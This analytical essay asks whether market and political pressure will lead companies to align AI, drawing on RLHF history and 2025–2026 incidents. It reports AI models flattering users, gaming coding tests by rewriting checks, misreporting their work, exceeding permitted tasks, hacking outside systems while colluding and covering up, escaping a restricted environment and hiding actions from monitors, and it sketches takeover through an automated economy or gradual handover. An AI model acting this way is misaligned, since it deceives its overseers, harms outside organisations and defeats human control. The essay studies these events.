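But an AI that killed everyone, and not just a great many people, would have to manage without human labor. Today people run the power stations, make the chips and replace the broken parts. An AI with plans for the distant future would need machines that could do all this before it got rid of humans. That would take a whole automated economy, which is far harder to build or hide than a weapon.

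This protection depends on the AI wanting to survive. It would not restrain a person who wanted only to destroy and used AI to do it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing sceptics of technological doom, finds little evidence that AI agents act on motives of their own. It still warns that governments, criminals and others could use AI to do terrible damage, even if the software is not autonomous.

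How capable AI must be to help with serious harm depends on the kind of harm. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial, with 153 participants, of whether AI helps novices with work in a biology laboratory. They found no significant effect on the main outcome. This is some evidence that knowledge alone doesn't replace practical skill, much as Mukunda would expect. It is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because a trial of that size with two equal groups would miss a rise in the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent more often than not. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who already have the practical skills, or about models released since.

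Hands-on skill is much less of a barrier in attacks on computers, because the AI can do the work itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Breakthrough Journal, the agents communicated secretly, disobeyed instructions and covered up their cheating. They did not need to be far more intelligent than people to do this. But they were detected, and breaking into one company is far less than disabling a country.

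Limits on intelligence therefore protect people most where an attacker has to do difficult physical work, and less where the attack takes place entirely on computers. If current AI is already capable enough for some kinds of harm, a ceiling above its present level will not prevent them.

### Power that nobody has to seize

Everything so far assumes a contest, but people might give AI power because it is useful. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that power comes mostly from authority and trust. He writes that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Physicists don't run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

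Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, but he doubts that training it for work such as coding will make it good at getting power. This supports Hanania's doubts about a lone schemer. But Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". Authority and trust would not protect people in that case, because people would be giving them away. A limit on intelligence would not help much either, because an automated company can win customers by charging less and doesn't need a genius to run it.

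One of Hanania's readers thought this might happen if AI became more and more useful to industry and finance until nobody could do without it. It would then be connected to every important source of power before any conflict began. The reader thought AI might not have to be very clever to reach that point. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has also warned against accepting a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang expects far more capable machines than Hanania's reader does, and believes the industry can avoid a handover if companies change course.

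People can take back power they have given away. A company's board can dismiss a chief executive who understands the business much better than the directors do. The banks, the courts and the staff will follow the board's decision, so the directors don't have to outwit the chief executive. People could keep the same kind of authority over AI that is better than them at almost everything.

People can dismiss an AI as long as the banks, the courts and the staff still answer to people. If AI does most of their work too, the order has to be carried out by the same systems it is meant to dismiss. Competition makes withdrawal harder even if the AI cooperates, because a company that gives up its AI may lose business to one that keeps it. People can probably reverse a small handover easily. If they keep extending it, they may lose the ability to reverse it without ever deciding to, which would be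 a catastrophe even though no AI had defeated anyone.

### Which limits would last?

Some limits would only delay an AI. Slow experiments, missing data and the time needed to build factories matter less as it runs more experiments, gathers data and gets more factories. The delay is still valuable if people use it to improve alignment or their defences, but if they use it only to build more capable AI, they will face the same danger later.

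People would also be safer as long as AI depended on them to keep its machines running. This dependence may be their best protection now against an AI with the goal of eliminating them, but the protection weakens with each robot that can do that work.

Irreducible error would be a lasting limit on AI. It would make long secret plans unreliable, and an AI that cared about the risk of failure might never start one. But it would not stop an AI that could correct its mistakes as it went along, and it would also make the AI's behaviour harder for people to predict. A permanent ceiling on the quality of thought would protect people best where they had trustworthy AI near the same ceiling, so it is less of an alternative to alignment than it first appears.

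Hanania no longer relies on diminishing returns alone. In a follow-up, *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, he lists eight reasons for hope and gives each a probability, which he says he made up. One is a 25 per cent chance that returns to intelligence diminish so steeply that a super AI would have little advantage over people. He calculates a 12 per cent chance that all eight fail. Without diminishing returns it would be 16 per cent, so most of his optimism now comes from the other seven reasons.

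Limits on intelligence don't restrict how much authority people give an AI. That authority depends on what companies build, what their customers will accept, and whether either group can tell a trustworthy system from one that only appears to be.

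## Why would companies need aligned AI in order to sell it?

Customers pay for work done as they intended. AI is most valuable to them when they can hand over a whole job without supervising it, but the more they hand over, the more damage a single failure can do. A chatbot that misreads a question wastes a minute of someone's time, whereas an agent with access to a company's bank account could send the payroll to the wrong people. Customers will therefore demand greater reliability as they give AI more freedom, and developers who want to sell AI for the most valuable work will have to provide it. If misalignment causes some of the failures, developers will have to reduce it.

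### How reliable must an unsupervised AI be?

Suppose a customer gains V each time an AI completes a task as intended and loses L each time it fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the customer's average gain per task is

pV − (1 − p)L

If an AI succeeds at a task with probability p, a success is worth V and a failure costs L, then the expected value of using it is pV − (1 − p)L. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(V + L). If a success is worth $10 and a failure costs $90, the AI has to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. If a failure costs $9,990 instead, it has to succeed more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

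Near the break-even point, small improvements in reliability are worth a lot. If a success earns the owner $10 and a failure costs $9,990, an AI that succeeds 99 per cent of the time loses its owner an average of $90 per task. At 99.9 per cent the owner breaks even, and at 99.99 per cent the owner makes an average of $9 per task.

Customers can also pay someone to check the AI's work. Suppose a check costs $2 and catches every failure before it does harm. The customer then gains 10p − 2 dollars per task, so even an AI that succeeds only 25 per cent of the time is worth using, however much an unnoticed failure would cost. The customer stops checking only when the expected loss from unchecked failures, (1 − p)L, falls below $2.

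| Cost of a failure | Success rate at which unchecked AI beats no AI | Success rate at which unchecked AI beats checked AI |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | 90% | 97.8% |
| $990 | 99% | 99.8% |
| $9,990 | 99.9% | 99.98% |

A developer can sell quite unreliable AI as long as people supervise it, and much of today's AI is sold this way. Work that is expensive to check puts pressure on developers to make AI more reliable. A person can check a paragraph in a minute, but nobody can read 100,000 lines of unfamiliar code for $2. When checking the work costs more than the task is worth, customers must either trust the AI or not use it.

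Customers also have to find out what p is. If an AI succeeds at 3,000 tasks in a row, a customer can be about 95 per cent confident that its success rate is at least 99.9 per cent. A company that processes invoices can run that test in a day, but one that wants an AI to manage a merger can't, so it has to rely on the AI's record in other work or on the developer's claims.

### Is an aligned AI just a capable one?

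The formula counts all failures the same way, whatever their cause. Suppose an AI fails in 50 tasks out of 1,000 because it lacks the skill, and in 2 more because it does something other than what the customer wanted, such as rigging a program's tests instead of fixing the program. At first the developer gains far more by improving the AI's skill. But even a perfectly skilled version would succeed only 99.8 per cent of the time, which is too low for work where a failure costs $9,990. To sell AI for that work, the developer has to deal with the misalignment.

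By this reasoning, developers face commercial pressure to improve alignment only after they have fixed the more common faults. That pressure also applies only to losses that customers notice and bear themselves.

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the blogger Nicholas Decker says he thinks an aligned AI is simply a capable one, because developers use the same methods to make AI more capable and to make it do what they want. He sees little difference between training an AI to write code and training it not to kill everyone. He compares AI to aviation, where engineers have no grand theory of why planes crash, but when they find metal fatigue in an engine, they inspect other engines for it and build in backups. Decker expects developers to fix AI in the same way, with some AIs monitoring others.

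One of Decker's readers replied, much as MIRI does, that an AI's good behaviour in training doesn't reveal its goals. Decker's method works for faults that become visible while the damage is still limited, as metal fatigue does. The aviation example also overstates the market's role, because governments required many of those inspections.

### Taxes and windfalls

An aligned system may take more money, development time and computing power to build than one that is merely useful, and it may perform worse. Researchers call these disadvantages the alignment tax, as the online reference entry *Alignment Tax* explains. Nobody has a reason to release the unaligned version if the tax is zero, but nobody will build the aligned version if alignment would eliminate all of the system's performance.

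An alignment windfall is a method that improves alignment and also makes money for the company that uses it. A stricter definition requires the company to expect the method to increase its profits within 3 to 12 months. This time limit suits start-ups, which often plan only a month or two ahead. It excludes years of research into aligning superintelligence, even if the result would eventually be very profitable.

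The research assistant Elicit may be one example of a windfall. It breaks a research question into small steps that its users can inspect. Because those users' reputations depend on the answers, the inspectable steps help sell the product, and they also make the system easier to supervise. Tools for looking inside a neural network may be another example, since they can help developers find ordinary bugs as well as deception.

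Other methods seem to make AI less capable or less profitable. Training an image-recognition system to withstand deliberately misleading pictures often makes it worse at recognising ordinary ones. An AI that gathers money and influence for its owner might also earn more in the short run than one that holds back.

The same alignment method can be a tax in one market and a windfall in another. Suppose a method adds $1 to the cost of each task and raises the success rate from 99.8 to 99.95 per cent, and each success is worth $10. If a failure costs $90, the improvement is worth about 15 cents per task, so no customer will pay the extra $1. If a failure costs $9,990, the improvement turns an average loss of $10 per task into an average gain of $5, before the extra $1, so the developer can charge for the method and still leave the customer better off. As customers give AI more dangerous work,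 some methods that are taxes today should become windfalls.

However, companies can only exploit the windfalls they know about. A company that discovers a windfall has good reason to keep it from its rivals, which slows its spread. Academic researchers can look for methods with no immediate use, but few can afford the computing power to test their ideas on the largest models.

### How a safety method became a selling point

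The usual example of a windfall is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI using people's judgements of its behaviour as the reward. Researchers first used it on simple simulated robots and Atari games, then on models that summarise text. They wanted to train AI on goals too complex and subjective to score automatically.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet. It could do many useful things, but often only if users worded their requests cleverly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers changed this. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those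 rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model would score highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85 per cent of the time. In tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. People who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the preferences of the people who trained it.

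The extra training took less than 2 per cent as much computing power as GPT-3's original training. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, estimated that RLHF made up 5 to 20 per cent of the model's total cost once he included engineers, researchers and contractors.

At first, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a loss known as an "alignment tax." OpenAI's researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. Their reason was commercial: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

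In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model on its API, the service through which other companies use its models. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

This history is good evidence that a company will adopt an alignment method that improves its product, but weaker evidence that the market will produce such methods. OpenAI's alignment team worked for several years before customers could use the result, and it was studying alignment for its own sake. A company without such a team might have found RLHF later, or found something that pleased customers just as well but did less for alignment.

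InstructGPT also learned to follow instructions, good or bad. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. They also pointed out that OpenAI's customers and those customers' users may want different things. A company might want a model that keeps people on its website for as long as possible, even if they would rather leave.

### What followed InstructGPT

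The leading developers all adopted RLHF, and many now let an AI model supply some of the feedback. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, argues that they adopted RLHF mainly because they couldn't have competed without it. The essay also cites 2022 Anthropic research in which RLHF improved the abilities of large models but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters worse at some tasks. If alignment helps performance more as models grow, commercial incentives will favour alignment more as AI becomes more capable. Results from one method are weak evidence for that trend, though, and the essay expresses doubt that RLHF will keep working on much more powerful systems.

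OpenAI's o1, the essay's other main example, reasons at length before answering, which made it better at hard problems. It also did about four times as well as an earlier model on a difficult test of whether users could trick it into giving harmful answers.

Readers of the essay questioned whether alignment had paid for itself. RLHF rewards a model for being helpful and for refusing to do harm, and customers like the helpfulness much more than the refusals. If a developer told its contractors to judge only helpfulness, the model might sell better to people who resent refusals. Training for harmlessness could therefore still be a commercial cost, hidden by the profits from training for helpfulness.

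But a model with no such training can be a serious liability. Nathan Labenz, who volunteered to test GPT-4 before its release, used an early version that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful. At one point it suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow AI progress. OpenAI had a commercial interest in preventing such answers, even if the training also led to some annoying refusals.

Another reader made a more damaging objection, that alignment work may make AI more useful on average even if the easiest superintelligence to build is still dangerous. RLHF's commercial success is evidence only that alignment work helps on average. The market can prevent catastrophe only if safe systems outsell dangerous ones once AI is capable enough to take over.

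The essay reports a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, in which about 65 per cent disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. This suggests that most people in the field think windfalls are possible, but it doesn't show how many remain to be found.

### Would society insist on proof of safety?

According to one argument from 2023, pressure to align AI will come less from customers than from journalists, employees, company boards and governments. As AI becomes more powerful, the argument goes, these groups will refuse to accept a system unless its developer can show that it is safe. The company with the most capable AI might then be unable to release it because it couldn't align it convincingly, and whoever had a good alignment method would win the race.

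In February 2020, few Americans were paying attention to covid, and within weeks much of the country was in lockdown. People who imagine a superintelligence arriving in a world that otherwise looks like today's may be making the same mistake as people who expected life to go on as normal that spring. Regulators would never approve a drug with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. On this argument, society's response to AI will probably be clumsy, but it can still stop the launch of a product that dangerous.

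The argument also differs from Decker's because it treats alignment as a hard problem that companies are not on course to solve. RLHF depends on people recognising good answers, which they will become unable to do as AI begins to produce plans and programs too complicated for them to judge. A developer that improvises might end up with an AI that is only probably safe, which would not satisfy the public. The advice to companies is therefore to invest in alignment well before they need it. Even a 50% chance that society will block unproven systems would make a convincing alignment method enormously valuable.

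This is a good commercial reason to work on alignment, but it doesn't make the problem easier. Society can demand proof of alignment that nobody knows how to provide. It might then block the system, or accept weaker evidence because a rival country was catching up. In this argument, the fear of losing to China motivates American companies to solve alignment, but it could also persuade them to skip it.

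Political demand for safety can also fall. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance shifted the emphasis from AI safety to AI opportunity. Public scrutiny works best when a company wants to release something, so it puts less pressure on models used only internally.

The history of solar power suggests how to prepare before the pressure arrives. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and less than 30 cents today, after decades of research, public support and growing production. In 2015 the conservative city of Georgetown, Texas, decided to switch to renewable electricity largely because it offered lower and more stable costs. If governments funded neglected alignment research now, alignment might also become cheap enough for companies to choose it out of self-interest.

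A buyer can check whether a solar panel works by measuring its output with a meter, but there is no equivalent way to measure alignment. A government that subsidised alignment might therefore end up paying companies to make their models more capable and describe the work as safety research. The price of solar power also fell partly because of heavy public spending, so the comparison supports combining markets with government more than leaving alignment to markets.

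### Techniques, markets and governments

People who expect "alignment by default" can mean three things, according to a short 2026 analysis. They may think that ordinary training methods are enough, with no special work on alignment. They may think that companies will have to go beyond those methods, but that competition to sell useful and reliable products will make them do it. Or they may think that market pressure won't be enough, but that governments can add to it with familiar tools such as liability law, safety standards and audits. Decker's essay mostly defends the first view. The delegation argument supports the second, and the prediction that society will insist on proof depends partly on the third.

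As a rough guess, the 2026 analysis gives a 15 per cent chance that ordinary techniques are enough, 30 per cent that market incentives are also needed, 20 per cent that ordinary government action is needed on top of both, and 35 per cent that people need something more unusual. On these figures, techniques and markets together have a 45 per cent chance of being enough.

One reader wondered why market incentives should add so much, since the researchers who build AI don't want to die and so already have a stronger motive than any customer can give them. But customers also show researchers what to fix, because millions of them find and report faults every day that no laboratory would think to look for. Markets therefore help most with problems that appear in everyday use, and fear of extinction has to motivate the work on the rest.

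### One requirement among a hundred

In 2019, before language models became a business, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah guessed there was a roughly 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra help from those already worried about it. His reasons, which had little to do with sales, were that he expected AI to improve gradually, giving developers time to correct faults, and that he thought developers would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else.

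AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* records a similar attitude among machine-learning researchers. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, described a fairly common view that researchers would try various ways of getting AI to do what they wanted, run into some problems and probably solve them. Shah said evidence about how researchers actually deal with problems could change his mind.

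Shah has since seen this first-hand as head of safety and alignment for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as versatile as a person) at Google DeepMind. In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he said he still knew of no compelling argument that AI would end up with catastrophically different goals by default, although he found the outcome plausible enough to work on. He expects developers to foresee most problems and to be able to practise on weaker systems.

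Shah's description of product development is less encouraging for the market argument. DeepMind has to produce a single version of its Gemini model that meets perhaps 100 requirements at once, including following instructions, running fast, speaking many languages and behaving safely. A change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another. Shah says the company cares about safety but can make only a few safety changes at a time. He advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic, and to bring them specific proposals that won't harm anything else the companies need. His team already has plenty of ideas, and its main difficulty is getting them into the product.

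If other companies work in the same way, a worthwhile alignment method may still not be adopted, because engineers could spend the time on other improvements that customers want, and the method might break something else. Visible failures can take priority over those improvements. DeepMind tests each new model for tendencies such as encouraging violence, and Shah says it won't launch one that does badly enough. When a problem appears after release, the company's fastest response is to add filters that block particular requests or answers, which can satisfy customers without changing what the model is trying to do.

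## What have companies and customers done when AI systems misbehaved?

If the market argument is right, customers will complain or leave when an AI product misbehaves, and the company will fix the fault to keep their business. OpenAI and Anthropic have had enough problems with their models since early 2025 to test this. Some cases went roughly as predicted, but in others the people who noticed the fault weren't customers, or the company had stronger reasons to act than lost sales.

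### The chatbot that agreed with everyone

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced ChatGPT's sycophancy partly to user ratings. The company trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably weakened the effect of the one that had limited flattery.

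Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns.

Complaints spread within days. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It started adding tests for flattery to its launch process, and promised that problems such as deception or unreliability could block a launch even if users seemed happy. OpenAI appears to have lost little beyond the update itself and some embarrassment.

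The correction was quick, as the market argument would lead us to expect. But customer feedback had also helped cause the fault, because OpenAI was following its users' preferences when it made the mistake. People may enjoy a flattering answer and object only once they see that the model flatters everyone. OpenAI concluded that it should trust such feedback less when expert testers disagree. It also had a better version ready to restore, which it wouldn't have had if all its models shared the fault.

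### Cheating on programming tests

Programmers who ask an AI to write code often supply tests that the program has to pass. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, sometimes cheated on them. It would write a program that only returned the answers the tests expected, or change the tests to match its faulty program, usually after several proper attempts had failed. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training or testing without doing the intended task.

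Anthropic had seen Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheat in the company's own evaluations and discussed reward hacking in its safety report, the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. It released the model anyway, and programmers soon complained. Some found that the model kept offering to delete tests or switch off checks that would have exposed its mistakes.

Market pressure should work here if it works anywhere, because the programmer who asked for the code suffers when it fails on real data, usually finds out, and can buy from another company.

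Anthropic measured reward hacking in later models by giving them tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Anthropic (2025) misstated some of the results in its May report on the Claude 4 models and corrected them in August. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's more recent results, compares two models from 2026.

| Share of impossible tasks on which the model cheated | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
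|---|---|---|
| Coding, no special instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using desktop software, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using desktop software, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less on all four measures. These tasks can't be completed honestly, so models probably cheat much less often in ordinary work. But more than a year after the complaints about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading Anthropic model still cheated on a fifth of the coding tasks when told not to. Companies may have little commercial reason to eliminate a fault that customers can tolerate by checking the work. Anthropic also studies alignment for its own sake, so customer pressure may explain only part of the improvement.

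Cheating also makes an AI's ability harder to measure. In June 2026, METR found that its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted the tasks on which the model had cheated, and it did not consider its figures robust. For example, a model might complete 45 of 100 tasks honestly, cheat on 20 and fail 35. Its success rate would be 45 per cent if cheating counted as failure, 65 per cent if it counted as success, and 56 per cent if the tester left out the 20 tasks. METR calculates time horizons from such success rates, so this choice can change its estimates considerably.

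Customers have the same difficulty telling whether an AI is reliable enough to work unsupervised. If they see only the higher figure, a model that cheats will look like a better product than one that reports that it failed.

### The model OpenAI decided not to sell

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It had designed the model to do complicated work with less human help. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking first.

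The new model gave up less easily on hard tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was not enough to make up for its other faults, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports. Jain also said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", which sounds more like an alignment tax than a benefit. The same persistence may also have made the model more willing to ignore limits, as MIRI's researchers would expect, but nobody has shown a connection.

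OpenAI abandoned the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its annual developer conference. Anthropic released a competing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions.

OpenAI's decision to keep a more persistent model off the market because of misalignment supports the market argument more directly than the other cases. The faults it found matter to customers who want to hand over whole jobs. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

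But OpenAI had to worry about government officials as well as customers. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Waiting also cost OpenAI less because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. A company whose only competitive model had failed the same tests would have had a harder choice.

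OpenAI, not its customers, found the faults, and it did so before anyone could buy the model. This case therefore depended on the company's tests and its willingness to act on the results. A customer who received a false report of what the AI had done might never have known it was false.

### When the victim is not a customer

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hundreds of agents had taken part during a test of their hacking skills. Investigators later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar methods to get into United Nations and Australian government systems, Asianet Newsable reports.

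OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These organisations could complain, sue or tell the press, but they couldn't punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription to the model that attacked them, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling their services.

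Anthropic disclosed similar failures in its S-1, the filing in which an American company describes itself to investors before it sells shares to the public. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

After the breach, OpenAI introduced monitoring software meant to flag unusual behaviour by agents within 15 minutes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had reviewed the company's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

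These changes make it harder for agents to do damage and easier for people to catch them, but they do not directly change what the agents try to do. Starting with security may be sensible, because a company can usually secure a system faster than it can find out why its AI misbehaves. Still, OpenAI's most serious incident is weak evidence that market pressure produces alignment, because the response was largely better security and the pressure for it came mostly from outside the market.

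### Why did the companies pause?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues in the policy that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, by the blogger eido-askayo (2026).

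Anthropic's Amodei wants the industry to slow down. In September he wrote that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself.

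Here competition worked against safety. Amodei thinks a delay could greatly reduce the danger, but his company, Anthropic, believes it can't delay unless its competitors slow down too. Its reasons may not be purely commercial, because stopping alone might only let a less careful company take the lead. Either way, demand for its products did not give Anthropic a reason to wait.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training later in the year. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face breach, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, the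 company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

Customers seem to have had little to do with these pauses. The September escape happened during research, so no customer had suffered from it. An indirect commercial motive is more plausible. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes treats rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as agents get more freedom, and expects it to affect investors through lawsuits and tighter regulation. On this view, a pause protects future profits even if no customer asks for it.

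Governments had given the companies reason to worry. In June, a government order led to a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration. The cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which its agents had probed American government websites. If that is right, OpenAI had an obvious reason to show it was in control. But the administration was also urging American companies to go faster.

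Staff have influence too. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors it could lose employees who feel it isn't living up to its safety values. Many of them joined because of its safety mission, and losing them would be expensive. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and Mowshowitz notes that its annual revenue was more than $6.6 million per employee. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep safety-minded staff happy, though it doesn't show that they caused any particular pause.

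Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, writes that some company leaders also fear a catastrophe could happen as soon as next year. At a conference in October, he heard several speakers suggest limiting the intelligence of future systems. He also found that the Hugging Face breach had alarmed people across the industry. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The speakers were anonymous, so readers can't check how much influence they have.

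OpenAI probably paused in September for the reason it gave, which was to secure a restricted environment that a model had got out of. Fear of regulators or of a much worse incident may also have contributed. Anthropic's call for a longer slowdown rests more clearly on fear of catastrophe. Neither case is much evidence that customers will make a company stop when its next model is dangerous.

### Sales rose through the incidents

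Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when the company disclosed its models' break-ins, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Revenue in the second quarter was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), and the filing's half-year total implies about $4.7 billion for the first. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion.

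Its customers also spent more. By the end of September, more than 11,900 of them had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The company's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

OpenAI's figures are less certain because it has not published them in the same detail. Press reports put its annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September. Such a large rise in six weeks is hard to believe, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Still, neither figure suggests that customers left after the Hugging Face breach.

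Anthropic's growth slowed from about 145 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz gives reasons other than the incidents. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, some objected to how long the company kept their data, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. If customers had been avoiding companies whose agents broke into other people's systems, they probably would not have moved to OpenAI.

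Customers put pressure on AI companies over things that affect them directly. In June, some businesses were complaining about the price of AI and looking at cheaper models, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. This partly supports the market argument, since companies that charge too much or sell disappointing models can lose business. However, they may lose little business if their AI harms outsiders during a test.

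Rising revenue doesn't prove that customers are indifferent to misalignment. They might have spent even more without the incidents, and they had few alternatives, since both leading companies had suffered break-ins by their own models. Many may also have thought that failures in hacking tests revealed little about ordinary office work. To test the argument properly, one would need to see how customers chose between two equally capable products with clearly different safety records.

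Companies sometimes give up sales for safety, or at least risk doing so. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. If that share applies to the first nine months of the year, it amounts to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Enforcing the policies therefore costs Anthropic revenue, although they mainly prevent misuse by people and have little to do with whether Claude is aligned.

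Investors also bought Anthropic's shares despite the risks described in its prospectus. The prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports a further warning that using AI to speed up research might make Anthropic's models more capable faster than it could develop safeguards. Anthropic sold the shares in November at $83 each, above the range it had announced, and they first traded at $111.50.

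### Does distrust hold back the use of agents?

Large companies are handing more work to AI agents. In its August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

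The other 60 per cent of large companies had not reached this stage. Possible reasons include distrust, the cost of AI and the time it takes to reorganise work. The survey came out only weeks after the Hugging Face breach, so it provides little evidence of how that incident affected customers. It does show that adoption has grown quickly despite whatever distrust exists.

Insurers offer a different kind of evidence, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Until recently, many business policies covered AI losses because they did not mention AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury,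 property damage and offences such as defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for offences such as defamation, and a third applies to harm from products and finished work.

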